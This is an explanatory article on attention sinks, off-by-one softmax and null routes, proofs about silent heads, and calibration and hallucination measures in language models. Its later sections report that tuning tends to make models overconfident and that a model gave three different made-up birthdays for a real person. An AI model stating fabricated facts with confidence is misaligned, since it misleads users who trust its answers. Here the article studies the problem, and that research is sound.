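# Attention Heads That Can Contribute Nothing, and Whether They Help a Language Model Say It Does Not Know

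## What it means for a head to contribute nothing and for a model to be calibrated

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks whose characteristic part is the attention head. At each position in a text, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, and adds the result to the model's running state. In the standard design the weights always add up to one, so a head has no direct way to output nothing, even at a position where no earlier word is useful.

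When a language model lacks a fact that a user asks for, it often gives a false answer as fluently as it would give a true one, when it should say "I don't know". This failure might be connected to the model having attention heads that cannot contribute nothing. Testing that idea requires careful use of the word "abstain", because a head abstains by contributing nothing, while a model abstains by saying it does not know. It also requires specifying what "hallucination rate" means, because researchers use that name for several different measures.

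### From the running state to a weighted average

The running state is one long list of numbers for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting encoding and everything earlier layers have added. Layers of attention heads alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output independently. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

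Each head adds its output to the stream, so a head contributes nothing exactly when its output is a vector of zeros, which leaves the stream unchanged. A head is silent at a position if its output there is close to zero, and it may be active again one word later.

To compute its output, a head first derives three shorter vectors from the state at each position, using three matrices that the model learned in training. These are the query, the key and the value. The query encodes what would be relevant to the current position. The key encodes what a position has to offer; Milewski (2025), in *Understanding Attention in LLMs*, likens it to a possible response to all kinds of questions. The value is the information that the head will actually carry over if it attends to that position. The head compares the current query with every available key by multiplying the two vectors number by number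 and summing the products. In the notation of Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, the score that position *j* receives from the current position *i* is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. A high score means a good match. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the weights determine the average:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

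One last matrix converts *y* to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it there.

The weights sum to one because softmax divides each position's numerator by the total over all positions. If every score drops by ten, the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor, so the weights stay unchanged. The weights therefore depend only on how well the keys match relative to each other, not on whether any of them matches well.

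Attention heads often have nothing useful to contribute. For example, Elhage and colleagues found heads, which they named induction heads, that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. When the current token has not occurred before, an induction head has nothing to copy, but it must still assign its attention weight to some tokens.

The constraint applies to the weights, though, and a head's output also depends on the values. If the value vectors at the attended positions are tiny, so is their average. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel. For example, equal weights on three perpendicular value vectors of length one give an output of length 0.58, and equal weights on a hundred give an output of length 0.1. An ordinary head can therefore contribute almost nothing, but only if the value vectors it averages mostly cancel or it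 puts its weight on positions where they are small.

### Three keys that match nothing

Suppose a head can attend to three earlier positions, none of them relevant, and each scores −2. The exponential of −2 is about 0.135, and the three exponentials add up to about 0.406. Ordinary softmax divides 0.135 by 0.406 and gives each position a weight of one third. The weights would be the same if each score were −20.

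Evan Miller, a writer of statistical software, proposed a small repair in 2023 in an essay on his own website, *Attention Is Off By One*. The repair adds one to the denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The three irrelevant positions now share a weight of 0.406 / 1.406 = 0.29, or just under 0.10 each. The other 0.71 is not assigned to any position. The absolute level of the scores now also matters. If each score were −5, the three positions would share only 2% of the weight, while at +5 they would share 99.8% and the head would behave almost exactly like an ordinary one.

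Wang describes the one added to the denominator as a phantom key, an extra position that no token occupies, with a score of zero (the exponential of zero is one) and a value of zero. Because its value is zero, any weight on the phantom key adds nothing to the head's output. Its score need not be zero. With a score of 4, its term in the denominator becomes 54.6, which leaves the three real positions with 0.406 out of 55.0, or 0.7% of the weight, so the head contributes almost nothing. Designers have since let each head learn this score, called the sink logit, and others have added gates that scale down a head's output.

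The head in this example contributes almost nothing because the phantom's value is zero. If the value were some other vector, the head would write that vector into the residual stream at more than 99% strength.

Miller's essay was about making models easier to compress, not about truthfulness. It built on *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), in which Bondarenko and colleagues argued that training pushes some heads toward a "no-op", a step that leaves the residual stream unchanged. Ordinary softmax gives weights close enough to zero only when the scores are far apart, so training keeps pushing them further apart. This produces scattered, extremely large numbers inside the model, which make it hard to store the model's numbers in fewer bits.

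### Attention sinks

Trained models contain something very like the key with a score of 4, although nobody put it there. In the summer of 2023 Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, was trying to make language models handle conversations longer than those in their training. Keeping only the most recent tokens was the obvious way to save memory. As Xiao recounts in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, models that had been writing coherent text produced nonsense as soon as the first few tokens were gone, even when those tokens were only a start marker or a word like "the". Across most layers of Meta's Llama 2, those first tokens received large amounts of attention whatever the model was predicting. Permanently keeping just four of them alongside the recent text let the models run stably over four million tokens.

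Xiao gave the name "attention sink" to a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of attention whatever it contains. In the models that *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul et al., 2025) set out to improve, the first token received 65% of all attention. Before Xiao named the pattern, researchers studying BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had seen heads attend heavily to punctuation and to the marker between sentences, and had suggested that this attention served as a no-op.

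Whether a head that attends heavily to a sink is silent also depends on the length of the sink's value vector, called its value norm. Across the models examined in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), sink tokens had the smallest value norms of any tokens in the input, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on one contributes almost nothing. Sinks are usually explained as a place for heads to put their weight when nothing else matches, since the first token is always available and training makes its value vector small. Miller had called ordinary attention a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed"; on this account, sinks give heads a way to abstain in effect. Wang also cites a 2026 proof by Ran-Milo that some tasks make sinks necessary.

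### Calibration

So far "abstention" has meant head-level abstention, in which a head adds nothing or almost nothing to the residual stream. In answer-level abstention, which is what a user sees, the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that any model must somehow signal "I don't know" when it cannot predict correctly, and that most models in practical use lack this ability. To signal this at the right moments, a model needs a usable measure of how likely it is to be right.

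Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. If a calibrated weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. A language model's confidence may be a figure it states when asked, or it may be implied by the probability it assigns to its own answer. These two can differ, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

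The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers fall into it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

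Here *n* is the number of answers and *B* with subscript *m* is the *m*-th bin. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy example in which an image classifier labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad and gets six right. With five equal-width bins, two are empty and the other three are as follows.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
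|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of about 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the classifier was 87% confident on average but right two-thirds of the time.

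ECE has weaknesses that matter when differences between models are small. Pavlovic shows how much it depends on the choice of bins by sorting the same nine answers from the same classifier into ten bins. The ECE then rises to about 0.18, or to 0.24 if the one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of its two possible bins.

A program can also have a low ECE while knowing very little. If seven pictures in ten are cats, a program that outputs "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero. Evaluators therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as one and a wrong answer as zero. The nine answers above have a Brier score of 0.22. A simpler figure is accuracy minus average confidence, which *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026)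 calls calibration bias. For these answers it is −0.05, which indicates overconfidence overall.

A model can have either calibration or answer-level abstention without the other. It could guess an answer and accurately report a 20% chance of being right. Another model could decline half of all questions and still be highly overconfident on the rest.

### Wrong answers, refusals and two hallucination rates

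Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked language models 6,000 difficult factual questions without access to documents or tools, and told the models that declining was better than being wrong. They graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, with a reference answer of 24.8, the reply "24.8" was correct, "25" was partially correct, "28.0" was incorrect, and a reply that admitted uncertainty counted as not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions graded correct, and the abstention rate is the share graded not attempted.

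The hallucination rate is commonly defined as wrong answers as a share of either all questions or only those the model did not answer fully correctly. Jackson and colleagues use the second definition, which measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one, rather than a partial answer or none.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 5, while a weaker model gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. As a share of all questions, the hallucination rate is 15% for the first model and 30% for the weaker one. As a share of the questions each model did not get right, the rates are 75% and 50%. The second measure makes the weaker model look more honest, and perhaps it is, but it will mislead its users more often because it gives twice as many wrong answers.

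The two versions of the hallucination rate differ just as widely in real results. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly, or about 49% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but it gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions it did not answer correctly, or about 22% of all questions.

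Some papers use a third meaning. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as any answer to a question on which the model should have abstained, and its accuracy measure counts a correct refusal as a success. One of its tests has a hundred items that all call for a refusal, so a program that refused everything would score 100%. Jackson and colleagues note that the same strategy would have come fourth out of 36 models on AA-Omniscience, whose main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A fall in either hallucination rate therefore means little unless we also know how accuracy changed.

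### False from memory, or false to the document

"Hallucination" covers at least two failures that may have different causes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the context or instructions the user supplied. A model makes a factuality error if it invents a birth date for an obscure composer, and a faithfulness error if its summary of a contract includes a clause that the contract does not contain.

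The first failure, in which the model lacks the knowledge and gives a fluent false answer anyway, is called confabulation. The second is called contextual hallucination. In the contract case, the right information was in the text. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, so a change to attention might help there without helping with the composer's birth date. A result about one kind of failure is therefore at most weak evidence about the other.

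A false answer from memory is not always a confabulation. The model may be repeating a popular misconception that it learned from many examples in training. A grader that looks for an exact match will also mark a valid answer wrong if the answer is missing from its list.

Confident false answers do the most damage and are the hardest to detect. One common detection method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high certainty.

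### The conjecture in four links

The idea that silent heads and honest answers are connected can now be stated as a chain:

1. In a standard transformer, heads cannot be silent when they have nothing relevant to read.
2. Their forced output puts noise into the residual stream.
3. That noise produces confident false answers.
4. Letting heads be silent would therefore make a model's answers more honest: fewer confabulations, better calibration, or more readiness to say "I don't know".

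"Noise" in the second link means information that a head writes only because it had to write something. Wang also uses the word for interference between features. Models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so even a relevant value vector carries traces of unrelated features, which the head passes on with the relevant information. Letting a head contribute nothing does not reduce this interference while the head is active.

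Each link needs a different kind of evidence. The first depends partly on mathematics and partly on what trained models do with their sinks. The second requires measuring what heads write when nothing matches, and whether later layers remove it. The third is a causal claim about behaviour. A correlation between odd attention patterns and false answers would be consistent with it, but the model's not knowing the answer could equally well explain both. The fourth requires testing models that differ only in whether their heads can be silent on questions they cannot answer, because slightly better text prediction does not show that a model is more honest.

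Some of the links could also be true while others are false. Forced output might be noise that makes answers clumsier or less certain, but not confidently false. And a change that lets heads contribute nothing might improve honesty for a reason unrelated to noise. The fourth link's prediction would then come true even though the third link was false.

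## Proofs about what a softmax head can and cannot do

An ordinary head can use an attention sink to contribute almost nothing, but it may not need one. The sink could be a by-product of training, and perhaps a head could contribute just as little by averaging values that cancel. The first link of the conjecture is that heads in a standard transformer must contribute something even when they have nothing relevant to read. Whether this is true depends on whether heads need sinks, and proofs can settle part of that question.

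### The trigger task

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) reduces the problem to a small artificial task. Every sequence begins with a start marker and has one trigger token at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. For a start marker followed by A, B, a trigger C and then D, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, (A + B + C)/3 and 0.

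Each token is a list of at least five numbers. The first three are labels that distinguish the start marker, the trigger and ordinary tokens, and the rest are random content. The model is a single attention head with no feed-forward layer or residual stream, so the head's output is the model's output. Ran-Milo scores the model by its worst-case error η, the largest distance between output and target at any position of any possible sequence.

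The first theorem is that a single-layer softmax model with a small enough η must have a sink. Pick any ε and δ above zero, however small. There is then an error level such that every model at or below it satisfies

$$a_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the sequences. Position 1 is the start marker, so almost all the weight goes there whenever the head should be silent. The theorem covers every setting of the model's parameters, so it makes no difference how anyone trained the model.

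### Why the values would have to vanish

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model has a tiny error but still puts a fair share of its weight on ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero. Let *v*(*z*) be the vector the head would output if it put all its weight on token *z*.

At position 1 the head can attend only to the start marker, and the target is zero, so *v*(start) has length at most η. At position 2, which holds an ordinary token *z*, the head takes a weighted average of *v*(start) and *v*(*z*), and the target is again zero. The contribution from *z*, its weight times *v*(*z*), can therefore be no longer than 2η, so the head can give *z* substantial weight only if *v*(*z*) is short. For example, if η is 0.001 and the weight on *z* is 0.1, then *v*(*z*) has length at most 0.02.

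That makes the head perform badly at the trigger. Suppose *z* stays at position 2 and a trigger *t* is at position 3, where the target is the average of *z* and *t*. Since *v*(start) and *v*(*z*) are both tiny, the output is very nearly a multiple of *v*(*t*), whatever *z* is. Now suppose a token *z′* replaces *z*, where *v*(*z′*) is also tiny and *z′* differs from *z* in one content number, say −0.4 instead of 0.4. The target moves by 0.4, but the output can hardly move except along the direction of *v*(*t*).

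The head could still carry one content number along the direction of *v*(*t*) by varying how strongly it attends to *t*. But tokens have at least two content numbers, and a single direction cannot align with both. For at least one of them, 0.28 or more of the target's movement lies outside that direction, where the outputs can differ by at most about 0.04. The model's error is therefore far larger than 0.001, which contradicts the starting assumption.

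For later positions, Ran-Milo uses the fact that adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weight on each token already there. A limit that holds in a sequence of two or three tokens therefore also holds in longer ones. Positions after the trigger need a further step, because the trigger's value cannot be small. Those positions must give the trigger almost no weight, which makes the sequence behave as if the trigger came at the end.

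Cancellation does not get around the result because the task includes very short sequences, and at position 2 the value of *z* has nothing to cancel against. This reliance on short sequences is the most artificial part of the argument, and a later proof by other researchers avoids it.

### Deeper models, and attention without softmax

The second theorem, for models with several layers, is much weaker. It guarantees that, among sequences whose trigger comes at position 3 or later, at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not identify which layer, and every other layer may have no sink.

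Without residual connections or feed-forward layers, a stack of attention layers computes one weighted average of the input tokens, multiplied by one combined matrix, so the single-layer argument also applies to the stack. But token 2's weight on itself across the stack is the product of its weights on itself in each layer. If it is 0.1 in each of four layers, the product is 0.0001, and the limit on *v*(*z*) weakens from 20η to 20,000η. The proof then yields a contradiction only at a far smaller error.

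The third result shows that the sink comes from softmax, not from the task. Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which computes each weight by setting negative scores to zero and dividing by the number of positions so far, not counting the start marker. The scores can be chosen so that an ordinary token gives every position a score of zero, and therefore a weight of zero, while a trigger gives a score of one to itself and to each ordinary token before it. For example, a trigger in position 8 gives a weight of 1/7 to each of the seven tokens after the start marker. The model solves the task with no error and never attends to the start marker.

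The first theorem extends beyond softmax to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never raises the weights of the others. It does not cover Miller's off-by-one softmax, because that function's weights on real tokens can sum to close to zero.

Ran-Milo also trained small models on the task, with sequences of 16 tokens and 16 numbers per token, until no error in a batch exceeded 0.01. On 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, the single-head softmax model put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation between sequences. A ReLU model reached similar accuracy while putting almost no weight on the start marker. The larger models had residual connections, which the theory leaves out. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, every head had a strong sink.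 In one with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the start marker almost no attention while others had clear sinks, which fits the second theorem. The ReLU versions had no sinks.

These experiments suggest that the result still holds with a residual stream, at least at this size. They do not include feed-forward layers, which make up much of a real transformer. A feed-forward layer might learn to subtract an unwanted head output, and then the head itself would not need to be silent. The theorem also concerns worst-case error, a stricter standard than the average error that training usually minimises. A language model could have a low average error and still fail on rare inputs, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

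### The apostrophe head and over-mixing

Ran-Milo modelled the trigger task on heads in real language models. One of these heads is in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe it as an "if-else" statement. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example sentence, the apostrophe has the largest value norm of any token and the start marker has the smallest, so the head's output is large when it attends to the apostrophe and very small when it attends to the start marker. They call the latter behaviour an "approximate no-op".

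Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need many such heads to slow what they call over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after dozens of layers the states at different positions can become so alike that the model loses the differences between them. A head that attends to a sink mixes nothing, so it does not add to this effect.

They support this with a limit on how far a small change to one token can spread. If the starting state at position *i* changes slightly, the resulting change in the final state at position *j*, after *L* layers, is at most

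$$C^{L} \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar a^{(1)} \bar a^{(2)} \cdots \bar a^{(L)}$$

times as large. Each route is a way for information to pass from *i* to *j*, one step per layer. Each factor is the attention weight on that step, added up over the heads, with a small extra term when the information stays where it is. *C* depends on how much a single layer can amplify a change. A route through three layers with a factor of 0.5 at each step contributes 0.125 to the sum. If sinks draw off enough attention to reduce each factor to 0.1, the route contributes 0.001.

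This is an upper limit, so changes may not spread that far without sinks. The proof also assumes the attention weights are fixed, although changing a token would normally change them too.

Barbero and colleagues therefore ran a direct test on Gemma 7B. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect on the states at every layer. The effect was much larger when they left out the start marker. This comparison is hard to interpret, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In small models that they trained with a start marker always in first place, removing it raised the validation loss, a measure of error in predicting text, from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first and had a normal loss. The sink seems to depend on the first position, which every later token can attend to,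 rather than on the marker itself.

Better evidence comes from models of about 120 million parameters, trained on the same total amount of text but in stretches of different lengths. Over-mixing should be worse in longer texts, so the theory predicts more sinks in models trained on them. Sinks were nearly absent in the model trained on stretches of 128 tokens and common in the one trained on 2,048. All the models reached similar losses, so ordinary text prediction over short stretches does not seem to require strong sinks, even if the trigger task does.

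Unwanted head output could plausibly do harm through over-mixing, which makes positions hard to tell apart. Over-mixing therefore bears on the conjecture's second link, but Barbero and colleagues did not test whether the models' statements became less accurate, or more confident when wrong.

### Zero output without the short sequences

Ran-Milo's proof assumes that any two tokens that can occur together late in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) object in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that this is a strong assumption. In many models a token's vector also encodes its position, so the vector of a token at position 900 never appears at position 2.

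They consider a head with two jobs. At "dormant" tokens it must output zero, and at "copy-paste" tokens it must output the vector of some earlier token. Besides using a sink, a head could in principle output zero at a dormant token by mixing earlier values that cancel, or by attending to the dormant token itself if that token's value is zero. Súkeník and colleagues rule out both under two conditions:

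1. The head's outputs, taken over all the data, span as many dimensions as its inputs. The head's value matrix then cannot erase any direction in which tokens differ.
2. In each sequence, the token vectors either are linearly independent or all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. No weighted average of them can then be zero.

A weighted average of ordinary tokens is therefore never zero, and the value matrix cannot turn it into zero. The head can output zero only by attending to the start marker, whose value Súkeník and colleagues assume to be zero (Ran-Milo derives this from the task). Informally, a head cannot give a token a value of zero if it may need to copy that token later.

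The converse is easier to prove. If a head puts all its weight on a start marker with a value of zero, its output is zero. In a model that has reached the best possible trade-off between accuracy and small parameters, such a head must also do something useful elsewhere, because otherwise setting all its parameters to zero would shrink them without reducing accuracy. Under these assumptions, a head switches off if and only if it has a sink. The equivalence fails for sinks whose values are not close to zero. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found sinks of this kind in image models, where they broadcast information to other positions instead of silencing the head.

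The conditions look reasonable for real models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, Súkeník and colleagues found that every token vector they examined pointed away from the start marker's vector, which places them all on one side of a plane. They also found that the value matrices keep the tokens' directions distinct. The predicted behaviour is common too. In 13% to 21% of the heads in GPT-2, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the start marker and the immediately preceding token together receive at least 60% of the attention, with a substantial share on each.

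Their general theorem also sharpens Ran-Milo's single-layer result. At every non-trigger position of every sequence, the weight on the start marker is at least 1 − *C*η, where η is the error and the constant *C* depends only on the token dimension and the distribution of the content. The total weight on other tokens is therefore at most *C*η, which shrinks in proportion to the error.

A head can also avoid mixing information between positions while still writing to the residual stream, if each token attends only to itself. Sinks are therefore not strictly necessary to prevent over-mixing. By one count, 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the current token, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. Spreading attention more widely does not always increase mixing, because the residual connection and the value matrix can counteract it, but Súkeník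 and colleagues rarely saw this in the trained models they measured.

They argue that sinks are more common than heads where every token attends to itself because sinks need smaller parameters, which training usually favors. The query and key matrices need to pick out only one position to make every token attend to a sink, but they must tell all the positions apart to make every token attend to itself. In the simplest case, with 100 positions that each have their own dimension, the parameters have a size of 10 units for a sink and 100 for a head where every token attends to itself.

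None of this proves that every sink in a trained model exists so that a head can contribute nothing (a no-op). *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) traces sinks to training, which in a simplified model drives softmax to put all its weight on one position. Both accounts could be true, of different heads or of the same head. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists as a limitation that the no-op theory of sinks lacks a worked-out account of training.

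### Adding a null route

*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary softmax with the off-by-one version. The paper is mainly about a design that uses a second softmax to mix the outputs of different layers, but part of its analysis applies to any attention head.

They begin with a necessity result of their own. Suppose one token's value has length at most *c*₀, and every other value extends at least *c*₁ in some shared direction, so that those values cannot cancel. If the head's output has length at most δ, the weight on the low-value token must be at least

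$$\frac{c_1 - \delta}{c_0 + c_1}$$

That is 90% when *c*₀ = 0.05, *c*₁ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The result doesn't require a trigger task, but it assumes there is no cancellation, whereas Ran-Milo and Súkeník and colleagues derive this from the task the head has to perform.

Luo and colleagues call the phantom key in off-by-one softmax a null route. When all the scores fall together, weight moves to it from the real tokens, which keep their proportions relative to one another. If no value is longer than *V*, and the null route takes a share *n* of the weight, then

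$$\lVert y_i \rVert \le V\,(1 - n)$$

In the earlier example of three irrelevant keys that each score −2, the output is therefore at most 29% as long as the longest value vector. This doesn't require any token to have a small value vector or to attract most of the attention.

The theorem shows that a head with a null route can become silent this way, but not that training will make use of the route. Luo and colleagues state that the effects on sinks and extreme activations have to be found by experiment. Off-by-one softmax also never reaches exact silence, because an exponential is never zero, whereas ReLU attention can.

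### The first link after the proofs

The first link is false if taken literally. A softmax head can bring its output arbitrarily close to zero if it has a sink whose value is zero. The weight left for other positions depends on how far the sink's score exceeds theirs. With 1,000 competing positions, a lead of 14 is enough to give the sink 99.9% of the weight. With a million, the lead must be about 21 for the same share.

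Softmax gives a head no direct way to contribute nothing. A standard head has to learn to send its attention to a sink when nothing else matches, and the model has to keep the sink's value small. The large score gaps this requires are a drawback, and they reflect the same pressure towards extreme numbers that Bondarenko and colleagues described in connection with compression. A null route removes the need for a sink token, but the head must still learn to lower its scores when nothing matches.

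This correction makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. Forced noise can come only from heads that have not learned to use a sink or that use one imperfectly, and the proofs do not show how much of this noise a trained model contains. They do affect how to test the conjecture. Ran-Milo warns that penalising attention to the start marker while keeping softmax may damage heads that depend on it, or lead the model to build an equivalent sink elsewhere. A fair test would give heads a direct way to contribute nothing, rather than only taking away the sink.

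None of these theorems involves knowledge, confidence or answers. In the trigger task, the sequence always determines the correct output, which is zero in most positions. The apostrophe head is inactive whenever there is no apostrophe for it to act on, whether or not Gemma can correctly give the composer's birth date.

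## Abstention at the output: the argument from next-token probabilities

After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the final state at the current position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then applies softmax again to turn those scores into probabilities for the next token. Like attention weights, these probabilities always sum to one, so the model has to predict some token even when it has no basis for choosing one. Kanber (2025), in *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, argues that this forced choice is the main cause of hallucination. The argument resembles the conjecture about silent heads, but that conjecture concerns the softmax in attention, and changing one softmax does not change the other.

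### An unknown birthday and "name any date"

Suppose someone asks a model for the day and month of an obscure composer's birth, and the model has no information about it. If it has to give a date, the best it can do is assign each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If someone instead asks it to name any date, it might assign exactly the same probabilities. You then can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a date drawn from them is almost certainly wrong, as in the first case, or a good answer, as in the second.

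Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and the second aleatoric, because the variation belongs to the task. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra data would allow a better prediction than 50%. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a language model's output distribution tends to flatten when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, but it may also flatten when the model has that knowledge and several answers or phrasings are valid.

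There is a standard formula for separating the two, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies to language models. It uses entropy, *H*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and θ the parameters of a model. The first term on the right is the spread of each model's answer distribution, averaged over many possible models, and counts as aleatoric. The second is the disagreement between the models and counts as epistemic. A company normally deploys one model, so it has no disagreement to measure. Even a hundred models might not help, because if none had learned the composer's birthday and each gave a flat distribution, they would agree perfectly, and the formula would count the uncertainty from their missing knowledge as aleatoric.

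### "I don't know" is also a string

The argument is correct about the probabilities of dates, but a model can write other things. In the birthday case it can give most of its probability to "I", the first token of "I don't know", and in the other case almost none. It can do this because the two questions differ, and the layers before the output softmax compute the scores from the whole question. The softmax only converts those scores into probabilities. So the limit applies to an observer who looks only at the probabilities of the dates, and it doesn't stop the model from expressing ignorance.

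Saying "I don't know" also requires heads and layers to contribute. If every head and every feed-forward layer added nothing, the final state would hold only the encoding of the current token. After a question mark, the model would predict whatever most often follows question marks, regardless of the question. For the model to decline at the right moment, heads have to carry information about the question to the last position, and later layers have to raise the score of "I", the first token of "I don't know".

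### Ordinary softmax models can be well calibrated

Measurements have for years contradicted the stronger claim that a softmax output cannot reflect ignorance at all, so that the model is bound to be overconfident. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of the letters A to D give the model's confidence. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included a chart with the same result for the pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained further to be an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints that chart next to one made after reinforcement learning, which shows worse calibration.

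Open questions are harder to assess, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The paper reports more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters.

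Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation directly involves the softmax output. Suppose a model's most common answer has a 70% share on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that answer's probability whenever its share is 70% would reduce the training loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce the loss. They then assume, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn, which they are only if the model can estimate how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token.

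This explains why step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, since a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked it out. On grade-school problems, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it well under 100% of the time.

Training after pretraining often makes calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models descended from Mistral 7B. The pretrained model and one trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between pairs of responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, across six pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and ECE by 13.1%. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label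 Smoothing* (2025) also finds that tuning causes overconfidence. It reduces this overconfidence, with almost no loss of accuracy, by using label smoothing, which trains the model on targets that leave a little probability for tokens other than the correct one.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), where models sorted short requests by what the user wanted, tuning worsened calibration in five of eight pairs and improved it in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. The pretrained Llama 3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.396, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good calibration on every task or by every measure of confidence.

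Still, the good results refute the strong claim, since models with ordinary softmax in both their heads and their output can be well calibrated. Developers usually keep a model's architecture the same when they tune it, so the architecture alone can't explain why tuning changes its calibration.

But good calibration doesn't prevent confabulation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The scatter suggests the model was unsure, but someone who saw only one of the dates could take it for a fact.

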